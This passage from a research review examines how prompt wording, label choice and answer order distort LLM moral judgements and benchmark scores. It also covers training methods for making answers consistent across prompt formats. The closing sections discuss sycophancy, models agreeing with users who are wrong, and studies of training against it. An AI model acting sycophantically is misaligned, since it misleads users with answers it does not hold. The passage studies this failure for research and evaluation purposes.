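The last column makes the largest model look less steady than it was, for the same reason as with Hua and colleagues' 12 templates. An 88% chance of giving its usual answer each time would produce a figure of about 13%. Some of the changes may also be noise, because Oh and Demberg sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6 and the comparison doesn't include reruns of the original prompt.

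Oh and Demberg also tried easy questions, in which one outcome killed people and the other spared them. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 99% correct with "Case" labels and 94% with letters, so it could generally follow the format. They conclude that the models can't reason about moral dilemmas. But the largest model may instead have had no clear preference in many of the dilemmas, so the label could decide its answer. In either case, a researcher who used a single set of labels could mistake a model's bias toward one label for a moral value.

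### No single neutral prompt

When several features of a prompt matter, researchers can test every combination of them in a *full factorial design*. Brucks and Toubia (2025) did this in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, using a task unrelated to morality. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of five countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first.

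They wrote 32 prompts for each of 180 groups of sets, covering every combination of five choices:

- letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *) as labels
- the usual order of the last two labels, or the reverse
- the usual order of the last two sets, or the reverse
- asking which set is "closer" or which is "farther"
- asking for an explanation or not

Each set appeared equally often in each position and with each label, so an unbiased model would choose the first option half the time and B over C half the time. GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time and B 74% of the time. Most people would probably put the sets in the order A, B, C and ask which was closer. When the question was written that way, GPT-4 chose B 92% of the time.

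The features also affected each other. Replacing letters with symbols nearly removed the preference for a label, with GPT-4 choosing % over * only 54% of the time. But GPT-4 then chose the first option 73% of the time, up from 54% with letters. Asking for an explanation weakened GPT-4's preference for the first option and strengthened GPT-3's. A prompt that reduces one bias in one model may therefore increase another bias, or the same bias in another model.

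Brucks and Toubia conclude that no prompt is neutral, because every prompt has to put some option first and give it a label. Swapping B and C is still a neutral change, since the question stays the same, but neither version is a neutral baseline for measuring the other. Their percentages may overstate the effect on clearer questions, because some of the sets may have been about equally close, which would leave more room for labels and order to decide the answer.

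### Why flipping a question once is not enough

Cheung and colleagues' results show that rewording a question changed the models' choices, but not which part of the change was responsible. Suppose a model supports leaving the call. The table shows how it would have to answer four versions of the question "Do you approve of leaving the call?":

| Verb | Order of answers in the prompt | Word needed | Its position | Verdict on the question |
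|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | yes or no | yes | first | affirmative |
| oppose | yes or no | no | last | negative |
| approve | no or yes | yes | last | affirmative |
| oppose | no or yes | no | first | negative |

If the prompt always says "yes or no", changing "approve" to "oppose" in the question means that expressing the same opinion requires a different word, in a different position, with a different verdict on what the question proposes. A model might contradict itself by answering "no" to both versions because it favours the word "no", favours the last option, or tends to reject whatever the question proposes, and all three would produce the same results.

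Reversing the order of "yes" and "no" separates position from word and verdict. But "yes" still always means the affirmative verdict. Separating the word from the verdict requires labels that can stand for either verdict, such as "A for yes, B for no" in one prompt and "A for no, B for yes" in another.

### Huang's crossed design

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) made both changes using 20 dilemmas, 19 of them copied verbatim from Cheung and colleagues' materials. In each dilemma, one course of action does more good overall but breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone, and the other follows the rule. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, answered 1.35 million prompts. Each prompt began a new conversation, and the temperature was always 1.

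Huang measured each model's answers in four ways:

1. The model rated how acceptable, or how right, each course of action was on a scale from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100. Huang varied the wording, the direction of the scale and the course in question, for 24 versions in all. The average rating of the cost–benefit course minus that of the other course, rescaled to run from −1 to +1, is the model's *stance* on the dilemma.
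2. The model answered "yes" or "no" to questions with "approve" or "oppose", in both printed orders. Huang repeated this with 12 different wordings.
3. The model answered with letters. Huang varied the verb, the meaning of each letter and the order, which gives eight combinations, and repeated the test with other labels, such as 1 and 2 or plus and minus signs.
4. The model said in its own words what it would do, and a second model recorded which course it had chosen.

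Some models refused to discuss two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use at most 18 dilemmas. The estimates for those 18 are precise because the number of prompts was huge, but they are much weaker evidence of how the models would respond to other dilemmas.

### Splitting one contrast into word and position

A model that treats "approve" and "oppose" as opposites should answer "yes" to one question about a course of action and "no" to the other, so half its answers should be "yes". Let *d* be the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers across both questions. A consistent model has a *d* of zero, and a model that always says "no" has a *d* of −1.

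For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, *d* was −0.908 when the prompt listed "yes" first, meaning that the model said "yes" only about 5% of the time. Huang's figures imply a *d* of −0.484 when the prompt listed "no" first, or "yes" about 26% of the time. The effect of the word is what the two orders have in common, and the effect of position is half the difference between them:

- word: (−0.908 − 0.484) / 2 = −0.696
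- position: (−0.908 + 0.484) / 2 = −0.212

The original −0.91 is the sum of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. The model favoured the word "no" and whichever word came last. Both tendencies therefore favoured "no" when "yes" came first, but they worked against each other when "no" came first.

"Yes" gained 21 percentage points when it moved from first to last. In Gallup's telephone polls, an answer gained about 2 points from the same move. But those were spoken questions on other subjects, and Huang collected no new answers from people, so we don't know how people would respond to the same combinations of verb and order.

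When Sonnet 4.5 answered with letters, it showed almost no preference for affirmative verdicts (+0.04), so it seems to have been avoiding the word "yes" rather than rejecting what the questions proposed. These figures are uncertain because the scoring program could read all four answers in only 43% of the yes/no sets. The letter answers were also incomplete, and the +0.04 estimate comes from only 11 dilemmas. As in earlier experiments, rigid scoring may have distorted the results.

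### A preference that the flip does not reveal

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looks nearly unbiased on the ordinary test, where it said "yes" 46% of the time (*d* = −0.08). But when it answered with letters, it gave the affirmative verdict 71% of the time, a difference of +0.42 between affirmative and negative verdicts (95% interval +0.27 to +0.58). Huang balanced the verbs, the meanings of the letters and their order, so none of these can explain the preference.

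The table shows the same measures for several configurations. The position and word columns add up to the flip, apart from rounding.

| Model | Reasoning | Flip | Position | Word | Affirmative verdict, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Up to 8,000 tokens | −0.22 | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | −0.32 | −0.09 | −0.23 | +0.05 |
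| Claude Opus 5 | Maximum | −0.04 | +0.02 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | +0.07 | −0.04 | +0.11 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | None | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | High | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.02 | +0.22 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the flip for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5. It left Luna's flip about the same but halved its preference for the affirmative verdict, an improvement that measuring only the flip would miss. After correcting for the many comparisons, Huang still found at least one bias in 20 of the 23 configurations.

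One explanation for Luna's results is that it favours affirmative verdicts but avoids the word "yes", and that these tendencies cancel out in the ordinary test. Another is that the letter format creates the preference for affirmative verdicts, since turning a verdict into a letter is an extra step. Luna showed the preference with all five pairs of labels that Huang tested this way, at every reasoning setting, but all five required that extra step.

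The preference also depends on the verb. Huang repeated the test with whole questions rewritten in the style of Cheung and colleagues, much like asking about leaving the call and then about staying on it. Luna's preference for affirmative verdicts fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters, and to between +0.07 and +0.13 across the three pairs of labels Huang compared, with all three intervals including zero. In the yes/no version, Luna now leaned towards the word "no" (−0.29). The +0.42 is therefore specific to "approve" and "oppose", and is not evidence that Luna tends to affirm things in general. But Sonnet 4.5's bias towards "no" was slightly stronger with the rewritten questions (−0.96).

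An undecided person can say no to both "approve" and "oppose", but Huang argues that indecision can't explain the bias towards "no". GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and Sonnet 4.5 on all 18, but only Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured "no".

### When a firm view looks like robustness

If a test contains only questions on which a model strongly favours one side, almost any model will look robust. To allow for this, Huang fitted a curve to each model's answers. If *θ* is the model's stance on a dilemma, the chance that it chooses the cost–benefit course is

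*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* ± *m*) / *s*)).

Here *m* is how far the form shifts the model's stance, added for one form and subtracted for the other. *s* controls how gradually the choice changes as the stance moves from one side to the other. If *s* is small, the model switches abruptly from almost never choosing a course to almost always choosing it.

Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. The same shift then has very different effects:

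| Stance (*θ*) | Chance in one form | Chance in the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 0.3 | 92% | 62% | 30 points |
| 0.9 (firm) | 99.6% | 97.1% | 2.5 points |

The question's form has an equally strong influence on the model in each row, but a researcher would find a great deal of sensitivity when testing dilemmas like the first and almost none when testing only dilemmas like the last.

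Three of Huang's configurations had small average biases in the yes/no test, for different reasons. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on most dilemmas, so the form could easily have changed its answers, yet the estimate of *m* for the word was only −0.03. This is the best evidence of robustness among the three, although the interval, from −0.12 to +0.09, still allows for a moderate effect. The same configuration favoured affirmative verdicts by +0.22 when it answered with letters.

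Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. Many of its ratings were near the ends of the scale, so the form could have little visible effect. The fitted curve suggests it favoured the word "no" and the first option, which work against each other when "yes" comes first. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had an *s* of only 0.03. It switched sides so abruptly that the 18 dilemmas can't show precisely how much the form affected it.

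Huang also tested whether the curve could predict Claude Haiku 4.5's average biases on ten new dilemmas:

| Bias | Average on the old dilemmas | Predicted by the curve | Observed on the new dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Position | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The predictions were close. Compared with assuming that nothing would change from the old dilemmas, they were more accurate for the word but less accurate for position. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. The curve explains well how a firm view can hide sensitivity, but this small test doesn't show that the curve can reliably predict a model's answers to new questions.

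### Free-text answers and graded ratings

If "yes", "no" and the order of the options distort a model's answers, a researcher can leave them out of the prompt. Huang asked the models to state in their own words the single course they would take. Two judge models from different families then classified 23,035 responses, and both found a clear choice in 97.5% of them. They agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored, and when both found a choice, they never recorded opposite ones. Misread answers are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

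For each configuration, Huang compared the free-text choices with the graded ratings across dilemmas and found a median correlation of 0.87. The yes/no answers had the same median correlation with the free-text choices once Huang balanced the verbs and the order to cancel out their biases. A model can therefore lean fairly consistently towards one course of action in a dilemma and still contradict itself when it has to answer "yes" or "no".

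Huang's results make it harder to infer, as Oh and Demberg tended to, from unstable answers alone that a model has no stable judgement. But Oh and Demberg tested older models on different dilemmas, so Huang's results don't directly refute theirs. Huang also points out that consistency isn't the same as moral competence, since a model can be consistently wrong.

A correlation of 0.87 still leaves about a quarter of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other. The correlation would also stay the same if a model were more willing to break the rule in its free-text answers than in its ratings by the same amount in every dilemma, because it compares the pattern across dilemmas and not the overall level. Each measure averages over many prompts, so the agreement shows a stable average tendency but doesn't show that any one answer is reliable.

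Several methods give similar results, which helps a researcher who wants to know which way a model leans. This is less helpful to a developer whose software acts on a single "yes" or "no", because the word itself or its position may have determined that answer. Huang tested only moral dilemmas, most of them probably familiar to the models from training. The methods might agree less on other judgements, such as whether a reply is safe or an essay should pass.

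## What training and averaging do to a model's dependence on form

Huang's balanced prompts cancel out a model's biases when a researcher adds up the answers, but they don't change the model. To reduce dependence on form, researchers have trained models on many forms of the same question, or had a model answer several forms and combined the answers. Both approaches can help, but neither has removed the problem, and training can also teach a model to ignore things that matter.

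### Three ways to train a model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples with known answers. Ordinary fine-tuning presents each task in a single template. The simplest way to make a model less sensitive to format is to present each task in several templates, in the hope that the model learns what the versions have in common.

Another method also penalises the model when its outputs differ between two wordings of a question. Training then minimises

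*L* = CE₁ + CE₂ + *λ* JSD.

CE₁ and CE₂ are the cross-entropies for the two wordings. Each equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer under that wording. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two outputs, and *λ* sets its weight. Suppose there are only two possible answers, *λ* is 1, and the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 90% under one wording and 60% under the other. The loss is then 0.11 + 0.51 + 0.06 = 0.68. Lowering the 90% to 60% would bring the divergence to zero but raise the loss to 1.02. The cross-entropy terms therefore penalize making the outputs consistent by making one of them worse.

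A third method trains the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads. It adds a loss term that makes the representations of the same question in different templates more similar, and those of different questions in the same template less similar.

### How well training works

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared all three methods on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of task. Using several templates generally worked better than using one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score on the worst template rose from 0.21 to 0.36 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.31 to 0.45 for Qwen3 0.6B. Several of the methods lowered the worst score for Llama 3.1 8B, which started higher. Whatever the method, the gap between the best and worst templates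 was still 40% to 57% of the model's performance.

The two extra losses seldom improved on mixing templates. In the Llama models, the penalty on differing outputs produced the most consistent outputs on familiar tasks but lost that advantage on new ones. The loss on representations made a model group questions by meaning very well after it had read both the question and the correct answer, which is where training applied the loss. After the question alone, when the model has to answer, the grouping was little better than with the other methods, or worse.

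Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same four models, tried the obvious fix of applying the loss at the end of the question. In the two small models, the representations of differently worded versions moved much closer together, but the answers became no steadier. Accuracy stayed about the same in one model and fell by 4.4 points in the other. Making representations similar doesn't seem to be enough to make answers steady, though the two may occur together.

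An earlier comparison was even less encouraging about training. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight small open models on examples in varied formats and tested them on 52 tasks. Fine-tuning raised accuracy a good deal compared with prompts that contained two worked examples, but it significantly narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst of ten formats for only one model. Adding a penalty for outputs that differed between formats lowered accuracy and widened the gap, compared with fine-tuning without the penalty.

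The two comparisons may differ partly because of the models they started with. Sadrieh and Štefánik began with models that had no instruction training, and the Llama models largely failed to follow the prompts at first. Seleznyov and colleagues began with models that could already follow instructions and so had less to learn from varied templates.

The scoring method probably enlarged the gaps too. Sadrieh and Štefánik scored each answer by the longest sequence of words it shared with the correct one, so a right answer worded differently lost marks. In the thesis, the gap between templates shrank for every model when it only had to rank the possible answers. Seleznyov and colleagues found the same pattern. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was 16 points when a program checked the model's text and 1.5 points when it compared the probabilities of the options.

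### No template is best for every question

Sadrieh's thesis also examines why templates are hard to fix one at a time. Suppose a model answers ten questions in two templates. In template A it gets questions 1 to 7 right, and in template B questions 3 to 10. The templates score 70% and 80%, a gap of 10 points. But the model gets five of the questions right in one template and wrong in the other, so the average gap on a single question is 50 points. Sadrieh calculates the *interaction fraction* as

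1 − (gap between whole templates) / (average gap on single questions),

which is 80% here. It gives the share of the question-by-question gap that no fixed ranking of the templates can explain.

The interaction fraction averaged 54% across the datasets and models. It exceeded 70% on ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one statement follows from another, but was only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every question. The fraction compares gaps between best and worst, so 54% is not the share of variance caused by pairings of template and question.

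A high fraction may partly reflect guessing. If a model cannot answer the questions, its guesses will differ between templates, but every template will score close to chance, so the fraction will be near 100%. Consistent with this, the highest values, around 90%, came from the smallest model on the hardest tests.

### Conflicting updates

During training, a program computes a *gradient*, which gives the direction and amount to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each template. For 57% of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates' gradients called for adjustments in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth because opposing adjustments cancelled out.

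The conflict is less severe than 57% may sound, because a parameter counts even if only one template pushes it in the opposite direction from the rest. If five templates, about the average Sadrieh used per dataset, each pushed parameters up or down at random, they would conflict on 94% of them (1 − 2/2⁵). The gradients pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones.

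To reduce the conflict, Sadrieh adapted two techniques for merging separately trained models. The first drops the smallest adjustments in each template's gradient. For each parameter, it then checks whether the positive or negative adjustments have the larger total, and averages only the adjustments with that sign. If four templates give adjustments of +3, +1, −2 and +2 for a parameter, ordinary averaging gives +1, while this technique leaves out the −2 and gives +2. The second technique drops adjustments at random instead of the smallest ones.

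For the two small models, merging roughly halved the variance of a question's score across templates, counting only questions that the model could answer correctly in at least one template. The lowest variance was about 0.06. If answers are scored as right or wrong, a model would have that variance if it answered a quarter of the questions correctly in half the templates and the rest correctly in every template. Merging reduced Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy by some amount but gave Qwen3 0.6B the highest accuracy of any method.

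Merging had no such advantage for the two larger models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a technique that saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Size and training technique changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, though Sadrieh suspects LoRA is the reason. Merging also did little to narrow the gap between whole templates.

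More consistent answers weren't always correct. Sadrieh looked at six questions on which Llama 3.2 1B had been especially inconsistent. After merging, the model answered four of them the same way in every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

### Changing the prompt or taking a vote

Some methods leave the model's parameters alone. Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*, wrote each worked example in a prompt in a different format. They also asked the model to rewrite each example in another format, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. The gap between formats narrowed on many tasks and widened on a few. These are two results for Llama 3 70B:

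| Task | Worst to best, uniform format | Worst to best, mixed formats |
|---|---|---|
| task1347 | 25% to 52% | 46% to 54% |
| task317 | 14% to 23% | 71% to 80% |

On task1347, mixing formats greatly improved scores on the worst prompts and hardly changed them on the best. On task317, it raised every score by more than 50 points but left the gap between the best and worst prompts almost as wide. The model had probably misunderstood task317 or the expected form of the answer, which is a different problem from sensitivity to format.

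Seleznyov and colleagues had more success with *batch calibration*, which estimates how strongly a model favours each answer over a batch of questions and subtracts that preference from each prediction. It narrowed the gap for six of the eight models and raised accuracy for all eight. But it assumes that the correct answers are fairly evenly spread. If "yes" is right for 90% of the questions, a model should usually say "yes", but the correction will push some of its right answers towards "no". When Seleznyov and colleagues tested tasks with that imbalance, the performance of batch calibration dropped more than that of any other method.

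A developer can also ask the same question in several formats and take the most common answer. On ten tasks, this reduced the average gap between the best and worst formats from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with no loss of accuracy. Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes made the smaller models less accurate, because one bad format could lower the average.

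Voting strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. If the model has a 90% chance of being right in each of three formats, independently, the majority will be right 97% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority will be right only 35% of the time. If it is 50%, voting makes no difference, so it does little when the model is close to undecided. Voting also requires running the model once for each format.

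### Splitting a score into its parts

Evaluators average over forms for a different reason. They want an estimate of a model's ability that doesn't depend on the template they happened to pick. Let *Y* be 1 if the model answers question *j* correctly in form *i* on run *r*, and 0 otherwise. Then

*Y*ᵢⱼᵣ = *μ* + *q*ⱼ + *f*ᵢ + *g*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼᵣ.

Here *μ* is the model's average over all questions and forms, *q* is how much easier or harder the question is than average, and *f* is the effect of the form on all questions alike. The interaction *g* is the extra effect of a form on one particular question, and *e* is the noise between identical runs. With *J* questions, *I* forms and *R* runs of each combination, the variance of the average score is

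σ²(*q*)/*J* + σ²(*f*)/*I* + σ²(*g*)/*IJ* + σ²(*e*)/*IJR*.

Take a model that scores 80%, so that a single answer has a variance of 0.16. Suppose that 0.100 of this comes from the questions, 0.001 from the form, 0.030 from the interaction and 0.029 from noise. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error in percentage points would be:

| Forms, with one run of each | For these 500 questions | For all questions of this kind |
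|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The middle column leaves out the variance between questions, so it is more useful for comparing two models on the same test. Its values are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of forms. The values in the last column can't fall below 1.4 points, however many forms the evaluator tries, because the 500 questions are only a sample.

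Running one form ten times would leave both errors in the top row unchanged to one decimal place, because repetition reduces only the noise, and with 500 questions the noise has already mostly averaged out. Spreading the ten runs over ten forms would cut the error for these questions by two-thirds.

Advice on repeating tests often overlooks the effect of form. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) recommends running 100 questions ten times each to measure the noise, then choosing enough runs to make it small compared with the variance between questions. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each prompt about 100 times. Both procedures measure the noise well, but they don't show the effect of form if every run uses the same template.

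The interaction adds almost nothing to the error in the average, but it matters most for single answers. In the example, if the model answered every question twice in the same form, it would be right in one run and wrong in the other on 5.8% of the questions, which is twice the noise variance. If the two runs used different forms, this would happen on 12% of the questions. The extra 6.2 points are twice the sum of the form and interaction variances, and nearly all of them come from the interaction. An evaluator could average over 100 forms and know the model's score almost exactly, but the model's answers would be no more consistent.

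### How many forms are enough

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for choosing how many forms to use. The evaluator first runs a cheap model on many forms, such as 100, and finds the smallest random sample that would usually give nearly the same mean and variance. The evaluator then tests the other models on a sample of that size. Lior and colleagues suggest a margin of one percentage point with 90% confidence.

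Under a normal approximation, the number of forms needed to estimate the mean alone is about 2.7 times the variance between forms, divided by 0.01². On MMLU, the variance was at most 0.0002 for four of the five models that Lior and colleagues tested, so about six forms would be enough. For the other model it was 0.0031, which would require 84 forms.

The result also depends on which forms the evaluator includes. Lior and colleagues treat all variations that preserve meaning as equally likely, although users write some far more often than others. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, uses their method with up to ten rewordings of each of 222 questions. One model, Qwen3 14B, wrote nearly all of them, so the results reflect how this model varies its wording, which may differ from how users do.

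Testing 100 forms in full costs 100 times as much as testing one. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce the cost with a method called PromptEval. It asks each question in only a few templates, spread evenly, and predicts the missing results. In its basic version, the predicted chance of a right answer to question *j* in template *i* is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ))),

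where *θ* measures how well the template works and *β* how hard the question is. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated how scores were distributed over 100 templates for the cost of two ordinary runs. At that price, the model answers each question in about two templates and each template covers about 2% of the questions.

The formula has no interaction term, so it assumes that a template that helps with one question helps with all of them. Sadrieh's results contradict this. The resulting error in a template's estimated overall score is limited, because PromptEval tests each template on a balanced sample of questions. But PromptEval can't reliably identify the questions on which a model's answer depends on the form.

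### Which figure to report

The mean score over forms is the natural choice for comparing models that many people will use in many ways. It matters less to a company whose software always uses the same template, because only the model's performance with that template affects its customers.

Maia Polo and colleagues recommend other points in the distribution for other purposes. The 95th percentile approximates what an expert at writing prompts could achieve. The 5th percentile suits a consumer product, whose users may know nothing about prompts. A percentile is also a fairer measure than the worst score, which tends to fall as the evaluator tries more forms.

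Even a low percentile describes whole templates rather than individual answers. If a single wrong answer could do serious harm, the evaluator should report how often answers change with the form, alongside the noise floor. The share of questions that the model gets right in every form is also useful if the evaluator states how many forms were tested.

### When a model learns to ignore too much

None of these figures would show over-invariance, which is when a model ignores a change that matters. Training for consistency could make it more likely, because a model can avoid a penalty for changing its answer by ignoring whatever text changed.

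Researchers studied the problem earlier in programs that classify images. Jacobsen, Tramèr and colleagues showed that a slight alteration to a picture of a digit could make people see a different digit while the program's answer stayed the same. Training a program to give the same answer despite small changes could make it more vulnerable to such alterations, because some small changes alter the correct answer.

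*Contrast sets*, which Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020, test for the same failure in language. They are made by editing test questions slightly, usually in ways that change the correct answer. In the example of the meeting that has moved to tomorrow, 16 October, replacing "moved" with "shifted" should leave today's date at 15 October, but replacing "tomorrow" with "the day after tomorrow" should change it to 14 October. Some of the older models that Webson and colleagues tested were over-invariant in this sense, since they kept doing the usual task even when instructed to do a different one.

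The best recent evidence about training comes from efforts to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes training a model to answer a prompt that contains an irrelevant cue as it would answer the same prompt without the cue, using its own responses to the plain prompts as targets. This made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to such cues. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also describes training on pairs of questions with and without a user's opinion, where the opinion always favours a wrong answer.

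If users are right more often than chance, their opinion is evidence, and a model that is unsure should take it into account. But *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, treats sycophancy as a failure of invariance and would penalise any change in the answer when only the user's stated view changes.

Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 45%, B 40%, A 10% and D 5%. Suppose users name the right option half the time and otherwise pick one of the three wrong options at random. Any option a user names then becomes three times as likely relative to the others. If the user suggests B, its probability rises to 67% and the model should switch from C. If the user suggests D, its probability rises only to 14% and the model should stay with C. A model can therefore respond sensibly to opinions without knowing in advance which are right.

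In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether trained models do this. They applied four kinds of consistency training to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using cues such as "I believe the answer is B". The methods respectively match the model's written answers, its internal activations, its attention patterns, and how often it gives the suggested answer. All four made the models follow wrong suggestions less often.

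Training also made the models less likely to follow correct suggestions. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong without help and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards, they followed both far less often. The drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

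The training data partly explain this. Only 239 of the 1,213 suggestions were correct, about 20%, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four options. Ignoring the suggestions was therefore a good policy in training, though it may be a poor one with real users. When the targets were the model's own unaided answers, training also taught Gemma to reject 144 of the 239 correct suggestions and Llama to reject 114.

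Gupta and colleagues tried two variations on the target answers, but neither solved the problem. One shifted the targets towards the suggestion as if it had a fixed chance of being right, much like the calculation above. The other corrected the targets using the true answers. Both preserved more of the models' tendency to follow correct suggestions, but only by weakening their resistance to wrong ones.

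The resistance also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, the suggestion always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Training with suggestions in several positions helped the models resist them at the end too, but for Llama it halved the effect at the beginning. Moving a sentence is close to a neutral change, so models trained to ignore one kind of change were still sensitive to another.

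These small models answered with a letter without reasoning first, and stronger ones might learn to be more selective. But Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tang and Khanna that trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models towards a similar target. Those models also became less likely to agree with users who suggested the correct answer.

Rewarding correct answers looks more promising than rewarding unchanged ones. According to Gupta and colleagues, Wang and colleagues trained models in 2026 with suggestions that were right half the time, and rewarded correct answers whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Those models still did well when the suggestion was right. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting good advice, while training it both to resist bad advice and to accept good advice could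 teach it when to change its answer. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* (2026) measures whether assistants accept valid corrections as well as whether they reject wrong ones.
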